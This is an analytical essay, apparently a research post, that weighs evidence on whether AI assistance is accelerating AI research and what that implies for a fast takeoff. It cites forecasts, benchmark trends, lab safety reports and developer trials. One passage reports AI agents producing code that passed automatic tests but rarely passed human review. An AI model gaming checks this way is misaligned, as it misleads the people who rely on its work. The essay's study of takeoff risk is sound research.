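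A company whose staff all work four times as fast gets much more done than one with four times as many staff, because many research steps have to happen in order. Redwood calls the first kind of gain serial labour acceleration and the second parallel labour acceleration. The exponents in the table apply to serial acceleration, so anyone who uses a parallel figure, such as the number of AI agents at work, will predict far too much acceleration.

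### What forecasts of a fast takeoff predicted

AI 2027's April 2025 takeoff forecast gives multipliers for software progress alone at four milestones: 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a "superintelligent" AI researcher and 2,000 for AI that is far better than people at everything.

The first of these, 5, is higher than Amdahl's law would allow. The forecasters assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster. If coding is 40% of the work, research labour becomes only 1.66 times as productive. They reach 5 by assuming that a company with almost unlimited coding labour would change how it does research. It could give all of its computing power to the most important project, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times). It could also design smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs and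 stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2), and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). The forecasters then take off up to a fifth because the AI coders would all be copies with the same blind spots. This gives a combined estimate of 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call a guess. Most of these gains come from using computing power better, so the multiplier depends on how much of it researchers waste today.

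The jump to 25 comes mostly from having more and better researchers. The forecasters start from the sevenfold gain for people who work 30 times faster, multiply it by 3 for having 30 times as many of them, and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. They then reduce the result to account for the lack of diversity. The factor of 2.5 draws on a survey of eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only average researchers.

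The continuity argument concerns the period before the first milestone, a superhuman coder. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* assumed that the logarithm of AI's multiplier on the speed of software progress would rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Halfway from the present to that milestone, the multiplier would be about 2.2, the square root of the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. The forecasters attribute about half of AI progress to software, so a seven-month doubling time would fall to 4.3 months, a change outsiders would notice. The *AI 2027* scenario reaches a multiplier of 10 by the middle of 2027.

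The group has since lowered its estimate of these early effects. Its revised model of December 2025, with median settings, moved the date of a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a weaker effect of automation before that point, and about one more from treating computing power for experiments as a separate input. Part of the change came from fixing a bug in how the old model filled in the multipliers between the present and the superhuman coder. The group says that corrections to the model changed its views more than new data did, and the errors it describes are real, so it does not seem to have lowered the predicted early effect just to protect its forecast from a flat trend.

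The revised model still allows a fast takeoff. In 38% of its simulations, once research is fully automated, improvements in research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments) are enough alone to make each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last.

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added a simple projection of the early stage, which assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above one, and full automation of coding at an uplift of 20. Uplift would then be 3 after five months, 5 after ten and 9 after fifteen, and would reach 20 after about 21 months. Ten months before the update, it would have been 1.25. Most of the rise comes near the end, so under this forecast one would expect a flat trend until now.

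Automating coding alone might never cause a visible acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, if coding is 40% of the work, a 2x coding uplift shortens a seven-month doubling time to 6.7 months, and a 20x uplift shortens it only to 6.4. If researchers can switch to code-heavy projects, the 20x uplift shortens it to about 5.6 months. A large acceleration would require AI to improve the choice of experiments as well.

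METR's simpler model, from February 2026, also predicts a small early effect. It puts the share of AI research automated by January 2026 at 25% to 50%. The model treats automated tasks as taking no time, so labour becomes 1.33 to 2 times as productive. With its low exponents, software progress is only 3% to 27% faster than it would be without AI. Yet the model's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and most of its simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The model rules out full automation and any growth that speeds up without faster-growing inputs, so it isn't quite a forecast of a fast takeoff. Even so, it shows that a barely visible effect in 2026 is compatible with enormous change within a decade. METR's note says that testing the model against earlier data is probably not feasible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

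| Forecast | Stage | Speed of software progress compared with no AI | A seven-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Halfway to a superhuman coder | 2.2 | 4.3 months |
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | 5 | 2.3 months |
| AI 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 0.5 months |
| METR | January 2026 | 1.03 to 1.27 | 6.9 to 6.0 months |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | August 2026 | 1.09 | 6.7 months |

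The AI 2027 and METR rows use those forecasts' own estimates of how much software contributes to progress. The last row combines Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2 with Amdahl's law, an exponent of 0.4 and an algorithmic share of 42%.

### How the predictions have held up

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. AI's contribution to research was much further behind than the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. So AI's abilities have arrived only somewhat late, with much less help from AI than the scenario assumed. This is evidence against the large early multipliers, but not much evidence against the arrival of automated coders, which evidently didn't depend on them. The Q1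 update also moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Claude Mythos Preview represented an apparent acceleration, with about six months of progress in three on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AI assistance could have doubled the pace only with a labour gain of about 5 on Redwood's assumptions, or 21 with the lower exponent and share. Redwood's best guess for the actual gain, even with Mythos in use, was about 1.55. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Wiblin thinks the model's unusual size may explain most of the jump. He notes that progress returned to its earlier rate over the next two months, although Anthropic's staff were by then using Mythos heavily.

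A flat trend is stronger evidence against forecasts that predicted more acceleration. Suppose observers measure the doubling time with a standard error of one month and find that it is still seven months. Relative to a forecast of no change, the odds that a forecast of 6.7 months is right should fall by only about 4%, while the odds for a forecast of 4.3 months should fall by a factor of nearly 40. The missing acceleration is therefore strong evidence against AI 2027's original account of the partial automation stage, but almost no evidence against the forecasts that replaced it.

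But a small early effect is hard to combine with an explosion later. A low exponent makes the effect of AI hard to see today, and it also limits what a much larger workforce could achieve after full automation. The newer forecasts avoid this problem by relying on AI that picks experiments better than the best human researchers, a change that has barely begun. In the revised AI Futures model, a fast takeoff depends largely on whether that skill improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With median settings, it doesn't improve fast enough to drive a fast takeoff alone, and each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before.

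## Whether AI progress has in fact sped up

AI progress has sped up, so the fifth premise is false in its simplest form. On most measures, progress accelerated in 2024, when AI was still doing very little AI research. A further speed-up since late 2025 is clearest at Anthropic, where AI assistance is a likely cause, and much harder to find elsewhere. To keep the continuity argument, a sceptic has to make the narrower claim that AI assistance hasn't caused any noticeable acceleration.

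### The steeper trend since 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each. The simplest is a straight line, which means a constant pace. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady doubling is a straight line too. Another curve has two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all other models. The rest allow a break at some date or bend upward by varying amounts. The most extreme is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

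A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, even when its extra bends only follow the noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, the researchers started with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve, and measured the error in its predictions for the next six months. Then they added one more model and repeated the test. They also tried several versions of the data, including one with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another version filled in the values between releases, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster.

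Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A simpler comparison of the best models before and after a given date shows a smaller speedup. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024, and that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

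Two straight lines describe progress that speeds up once and then continues steadily at the faster rate. If AI were feeding back into its own development, one would expect a curve that keeps getting steeper. The data can't rule out such a curve, because several of the upward-bending curves also predicted well. The researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 is the exception, since a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real break in the trend. But the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can easily train on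 the result. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### The time horizon

Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up by about the same amount. The original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. They report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. If the seven-month trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, the horizon would have been about six hours and 40 minutes in November 2026.

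It is less clear whether the doubling time is still falling. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in the first part of 2025. METR's latest figure is equivalent to about 110 days. These numbers look like the shrinking doubling times that feedback would produce, but other estimates for the period since 2024 range from three to four months, and METR has changed its set of tasks along the way, so the drop from 135 to 110 days could easily be noise.

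METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although it is sometimes based on a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size is too small to explain the difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of 3.6, but it could explain most of the difference between four months and 3.6.

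The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated the speed-up in 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so a model's horizon could rise through that range with little real improvement. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already above that range, and the horizon has grown about 32-fold since then.

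METR's newer tests also include work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good evaluation is much closer to what senior AI researchers do than the coding tasks behind the 27-hour figure are.

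In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that the time horizon misleads people about real research. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not be evidence about acceleration, since a measure that is always 33 times too high still has the right doubling time. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. This finding rests on four months of data from one company, but the data come from the kind of work that the continuity argument is about.

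### Google's straight line

The best evidence for the fifth premise comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its strongest model at the time. The main finding of the report's chapter on whether AI is speeding up AI research is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". End-to-end means the whole path from an idea to a finished model, as opposed to single steps such as writing code.

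Google measures its progress with a General Capability Index, an internal score that, like the ECI, sums up a model's general ability in one number. The scores of successive Gemini models rose roughly in a straight line over about two years, but Argon scored above that line. Google attributed this to more computing power and more organisational investment in the model, and did not treat it as a sign that AI assistance had sped up progress.

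During the same period, AI came to write most of the lab's code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives the report's figures: AI writes over 75% of production code, and the share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes repeatedly.

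One should expect automation of this kind to produce a straight line. If coding is 40% of the work, the 12% of changes made without much human help take people no time, and the rest take as long as ever, research labour becomes only 1.05 times as productive. This estimate is too low, because people also save time on changes they merely guide. If AI makes all coding five times faster, research labour becomes 1.47 times as productive. If algorithmic progress scales with research labour to the power of 0.4 and accounts for 42% of overall progress, these gains speed up overall progress by about 1% and 7%.

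Google could not have detected a speedup of either 7% or 31%. On the ECI, the two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 20 points and about 14 months apart, or 17 points a year. If progress had become 7% faster in April 2026, the best model in October would have been 0.6 points above the old trend. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Even a 31% faster pace, the prediction for a fourfold labour gain, would have added only 2.6 points in those six months. A doubled pace would have added more than eight, and Google would probably have noticed. If Google's own index is about as precise as the ECI, the finding is evidence against a large effect of AI assistance at Google but not against a modest one.

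In late November, Kavukcuoglu gave AI assistance much of the credit for the Gemini 4 models. The News International reports that this assistance covers the design, training and debugging of successor models. Much of his statement is compatible with the safety report, because AI can do a large part of the work on a model without speeding up progress, for example if fewer researchers are working or the problems have become harder. The quick series of releases is also compatible with the report, since models released close together can lie on the same straight trend line.

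Timing may explain a little more. AI's share of the coding roughly doubled between April and September, so AI could have had a larger effect on the models that followed Argon. But those models came out within weeks, and most of the research behind them must have been under way when Google wrote the report.

The two accounts disagree about why the models were so good. The report attributes Argon's high score to computing power and organisation, while Kavukcuoglu gives AI a major role. Perhaps the organisational investment included better tools for AI agents, in which case both are right. Each side also had a motive to favour its own explanation. A finding of acceleration would have raised awkward questions about risk under Google's own safety rules, and the head of a lab whose parent company plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year has reason to talk up its progress.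 The safety report deserves more weight because it draws on two years of scores, while Kavukcuoglu gave no number that anyone could check.

### Anthropic's faster pace

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress there has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at the question so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

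METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the comparison period begins in March 2024, it already includes most of the faster progress that came with reasoning models, so the new speed-up is in addition to that one.

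The estimate is somewhat fragile, since other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them would hide some real acceleration.

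A single large jump could also produce much of the apparent acceleration. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a sudden jump at Claude Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits it quite well. On this reading, part of the apparent doubling is a one-time gain from a bigger model, but some acceleration remains because a jump alone doesn't fit the chart.

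Outsiders would have trouble seeing the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that this reading does not fit the scores of unreleased models, which METR obtained from Anthropic. This is an example of how the fourth premise can fail. A company had apparently been accelerating for most of a year, and people who followed every public release could reasonably have concluded that it wasn't.

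METR's time horizon, which covers public models from all developers, shows little of the change. If the whole industry had sped up 1.9-fold, a four-month doubling time would have dropped to 2.1 months, or to 2.9 months with a 1.4-fold speed-up, but METR measured 3.6 months. A trend fitted over several years responds slowly to a change in the last year, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the twofold speed-up at Anthropic is clearly not yet industry-wide.

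Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted it to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and adds that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions, so there is no particular reason to suspect that the redactions hide a contrary result, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

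Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that closely resembles the test in the continuity argument. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy sets two conditions. Overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July.

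### What changed the pace

An acceleration is evidence for a fast takeoff only to the extent that AI caused it. There are at least five possible causes, and Epoch AI notes that several of them arrived within the same few months of 2024. Even so, the dates rule out some of these causes.

| Possible cause | When it changed | The 2024 break | Anthropic's faster pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
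| Training models to reason | First reasoning models in September 2024 | Fits the time horizon (October), slightly late for the ECI (April) | Already in place |
| More reinforcement learning | Rapid growth from 2024 | Fits | May have contributed |
| More computing power | Fast but steady growth | No change that could explain a break | Training compute does not explain it |
| Higher spending per task | Rose with reasoning models | Fits | Unclear |
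| AI assistance | Small before 2025, large by mid-2026 | Far too late | Fits best in 2026 |

AI assistance could not have caused the 2024 break. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's new code before February 2025, and the new trend was well under way by then. Reasoning models are the more obvious cause. Companies trained them with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, which would explain why progress sped up on mathematics and programming but not on WeirdML.

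Epoch AI dates the ECI's break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The date could easily be off by that much, because only a handful of models set records each year. But the rise may instead have started with improvements unrelated to reasoning.

Reinforcement learning could have produced a temporary boost. When it is a tiny part of the training budget, a company can use ten times as much at little extra cost, but it can do this only a few times before the budget runs out. Greenblatt had seen good reasons to expect such an expansion to bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. He instead observed a pace about 50% above the historical one, with no very large jumps. If the boost were already fading, the doubling time should be drifting back towards seven months. It was 3.6 months in November 2026, with no sign of such a drift,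 so either the boost has lasted longer than this reasoning suggests or something else has taken over.

Computing power has contributed a great deal to AI progress all along, but it could explain a break in the trend only if its growth had sped up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that this growth has not accelerated. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, likewise reports that METR is confident training compute doesn't explain the faster pace at Anthropic.

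Higher spending per task means paying for more computing power while the model answers. A reasoning model may write thousands of words of working before it gives a short reply, and its score usually improves if it writes more. A company could therefore raise its benchmark scores without making the model better at anything for a given price. This surely accounts for some of the jump between ordinary models and reasoning models, but Wiblin, who reviewed the evidence in July 2026, concluded that it contributed less than many people believed.

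Because people caused the 2024 break, an acceleration is weaker evidence of a coming takeoff than in the earlier illustration. Suppose again that a fast takeoff soon has a probability of 30%, and that AI assistance produces a visible acceleration in half of the worlds where one is coming. If other causes produce an acceleration in 10% of all worlds, observers who see one should raise the probability to 70%. But other causes have produced one within the last three years. If they do so in 40% of all worlds, then out of 1,000 worlds, 210 of the 300 with a coming takeoff would show an acceleration, and so would 280 of the other 700. Observers who see one should then raise the probability only to 43%, and those who know that reasoning models caused the acceleration should hardly raise it.

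AI assistance is a much better candidate for explaining Anthropic's recent pace. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, though Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times Anthropic's old pace, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times that pace without AI. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives a progress multiplier of about 1.6. Starting instead from the 1.4 for all developers gives a multiplier of about 1.3.

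Both figures are above the speed-up of a few per cent to 20% that most assumptions implied for the present level of automation. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. On Redwood's assumptions (an exponent of 0.55 and an algorithmic share of two thirds), a multiplier of 1.6 requires a labour gain of about 3. With the lower exponent of 0.4 and share of 42%, it requires a gain of about 9, more than twice what Anthropic's staff reported in March. So if METR is roughly right, either AI now helps researchers far more than it did in the spring, or labour matters more to AI progress than the lower estimates imply.

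The economist Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. Training compute is only part of what a company uses; researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues, a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power in the same proportion. He uses Greenblatt's formula:

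software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and computing power for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. For example, 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which would lower the multiplier from 1.6 to about 1.26.

His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and he doesn't show that it did so. METR also saw data on computing power that he could not see. Even if he is right, AI would have indirectly caused some of the remainder, since the company would have moved the chips to research because AI had made research more productive. The distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for forecasting because a company has a limited number of chips to move from other uses.

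Davidson raises another possibility, that AI progress has become easier. Some of the recent speed-up came from methods such as reinforcement learning, which gave researchers more progress for the same effort. He points out that anyone who doubts that AI labour drove the acceleration should put more weight on this explanation, because the faster progress must have some cause. Easier progress would also be relevant to a takeoff, because if each unit of research yields more than people thought, so will research by machines.

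### The missing counterfactual

Finding the cause of an acceleration is hard because nobody can observe how fast AI would have progressed without AI assistance. A steady trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. Research may be getting harder while AI assistance increases just enough to offset the difficulty, in which case progress would look steady even though AI was contributing a great deal.

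Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, while a company's staff and chips supply only 1.2 times as much. To keep the doubling time at six months, AI has to multiply the company's research output by a further factor of 1.25 with each doubling.

| Doublings completed | Research needed for the next doubling | Research from staff and chips | Factor added by AI | Next doubling with AI, months | Next doubling if the company stopped using AI, months |
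|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 6 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 6 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 2.07 | 2.44 | 6 | 14.6 |

After two years, AI makes the company's progress 2.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be. An observer who knows only the doubling times would conclude that AI has no effect.

This can't explain every flat trend. Research was already getting harder before AI could help, and companies kept up by adding people and chips. AI's help can leave the trend steady now only if those other inputs have started to grow more slowly or the difficulty has started to rise faster. Otherwise AI would be adding to an effort that was already enough to sustain the trend, and the doubling time would shrink.

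This could plausibly have happened in two ways. Companies may hire fewer researchers because AI agents do some of their work. Or the easy gains from reinforcement learning may be running out, so that progress would have slowed in 2026 without help from AI. METR's account of Anthropic fits the second explanation fairly well. In that account, other factors accounted for much of the progress in late 2025, and AI accounted for most of it by autumn 2026. On a chart, such a shift in causes could look like a single steady trend.

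Google's index may mask a similar effect. Its line stayed roughly straight while AI took over most of the coding, but the line alone can't show whether it would have bent downward without AI. To find out, Google would have to compare how fast its staff and computing power grew over those two years with how fast they grew in earlier periods. If both grew as fast as before and research got harder at the usual rate, AI has added little. If either grew more slowly, AI may have made up the difference.

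This reply also gives some reason to doubt a fast takeoff. If rising difficulty can offset a 2.4-fold gain in research output within two years, research is getting harder very quickly, and fully automated research would face the same rising difficulty. In the example, AI's contribution has to grow by a quarter with every doubling just to keep the pace steady. To shorten the doubling time, it would have to keep growing faster than that.

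## AI systems too weak or too newly adopted to matter

Another possible reason for the missing acceleration, besides rising difficulty, is that AI assistance had little effect on research until recently. AI systems before 2026 may have been too unreliable to speed up research, or researchers may have barely started to use them. If so, the steady trends of those years are not evidence about how automation affects the pace of progress. On this view, the third premise, that AI does a substantial share of the research, was false in the past but is true now. The explanation will therefore fail if heavy use continues for long enough without acceleration, so assessing it mostly requires finding out when heavy use began.

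### Why usefulness can jump

A model's reliability can rise smoothly while its value to a researcher stays at zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand. If she gives it to an AI agent, she spends 45 minutes writing the instructions and checking the result. If the result is wrong, she spends another 45 minutes trying to repair it, gives up, and does the task herself. With a success rate of p, the task takes her an average of

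45 + (1 − p) × (45 + 180) minutes

| Agent's success rate | Her average time, minutes | Her speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 225 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 180 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 135 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 90 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 68 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 45 | 4.0 |

If the agent's success rate is below 40%, the researcher is better off not using it. Improving from 20% to 40% therefore saves her no time, even though the success rate has doubled. Improving from 40% to 80% makes her twice as fast. Most of the gain comes from the last 20 points, which double her speed again.

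The break-even point depends a lot on how hard the result is to check. If instructions and checking took 15 minutes, she would gain if the agent succeeded more than 27% of the time. If they took two hours, because she had to reread everything, the agent would need to succeed 73% of the time. So AI should become useful for different parts of research at different times, and its abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

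Checking can also reveal that an apparent success was a failure. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. OpenAI released a batch of AI-produced mathematics results on October 6, 2026. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and also revised 14 others. Scientists outside the AI companies also spend time checking AI output. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that academic scientists follow up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request takes more expertise.

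### METR's trials with software developers

The best controlled evidence on early AI tools comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they already knew. They described each task in advance, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In the example above, a success rate of 25% would cause the same slowdown.

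On average, the developers believed AI had saved them about a fifth of their time when they had actually lost about a fifth, so they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points.

The study had only sixteen programmers and didn't measure AI research directly. Newcomers to a codebase might also have gained more from AI than people who knew it well. But if early 2025 tools slowed down skilled programmers at all, it would be surprising if the same tools were already speeding up AI progress detectably. So for trends up to that point, the reply that AI systems were too weak or too newly adopted to matter looks right.

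METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the study lost the developers and tasks that AI would speed up most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If such tasks made up a tenth of the new developers' work, measured by the time it would take without AI, the true saving would be about 13% instead of 4%. The lower pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, probably also discouraged some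 people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models cause "material acceleration", but its trial can't show how much, partly because AI had become useful enough that many developers no longer wanted to work without it.

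### What people say about their own productivity

Because the trial no longer works, most newer estimates rely on asking people. In METR's survey from early 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027.

The 2025 figure of 1.3 should be treated with caution because the trial measured a slowdown in the same months. Taking 19% longer means working at 0.84 times the normal speed, so a report of 1.3 would be too high by a factor of about 1.55. If people exaggerated by the same factor in 2026, their reported doubling was a gain of about 30%. This correction is crude because the two studies covered different people and the survey asked about value instead of time. But the rise from 1.3 to 2 may be more trustworthy than either number. If the exaggeration stayed constant,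 AI's contribution grew by about half in a year.

METR found other signs of exaggeration. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. They could see public work by two of the seven and were confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people contacted by email replied, and enthusiasts may well have been the most likely to reply.

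Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the small sample, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

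People may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an OpenAI survey that asked 101 people about a hypothetical trade. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make the remaining people about 1.67 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6). The implied gain is smaller if extra team members add less than a proportional share, as they usually do.

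### When heavy use began

The developer Simon Willison (2026) described the coding models of November 2025 as only incrementally better, but by enough to cross an "invisible capability line" beyond which many harder coding problems became feasible. That is one programmer's impression, but OpenAI's usage data fit it well. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

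Even then, agents were only starting to work as many hours as people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the total running time of agents in its research organisation was below total human working time until June 2026. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The Rundown AI gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher for October. Spending also rose. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. That is about two doublings in two months, consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

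| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
| OpenAI: agents' unaided success on delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI: the same for tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Anthropic: Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
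| Anthropic: share of research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Running time is a poor measure of useful work, because an agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt still adds eight hours to the total. Success rates are more informative. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish more than half of the shorter tasks unaided. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers save much less time when they have to watch an agent for mistakes than when they can leave it running overnight.

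The success rates also have problems. OpenAI's researchers changed the mix of tasks they delegated, so part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. At Anthropic, another copy of Claude judged whether each coding session had succeeded. Still, if the success rate rose from 26% to 76%, then with the times in the three-hour example, delegating would go from taking 18% longer than working by hand to taking 45% less time.

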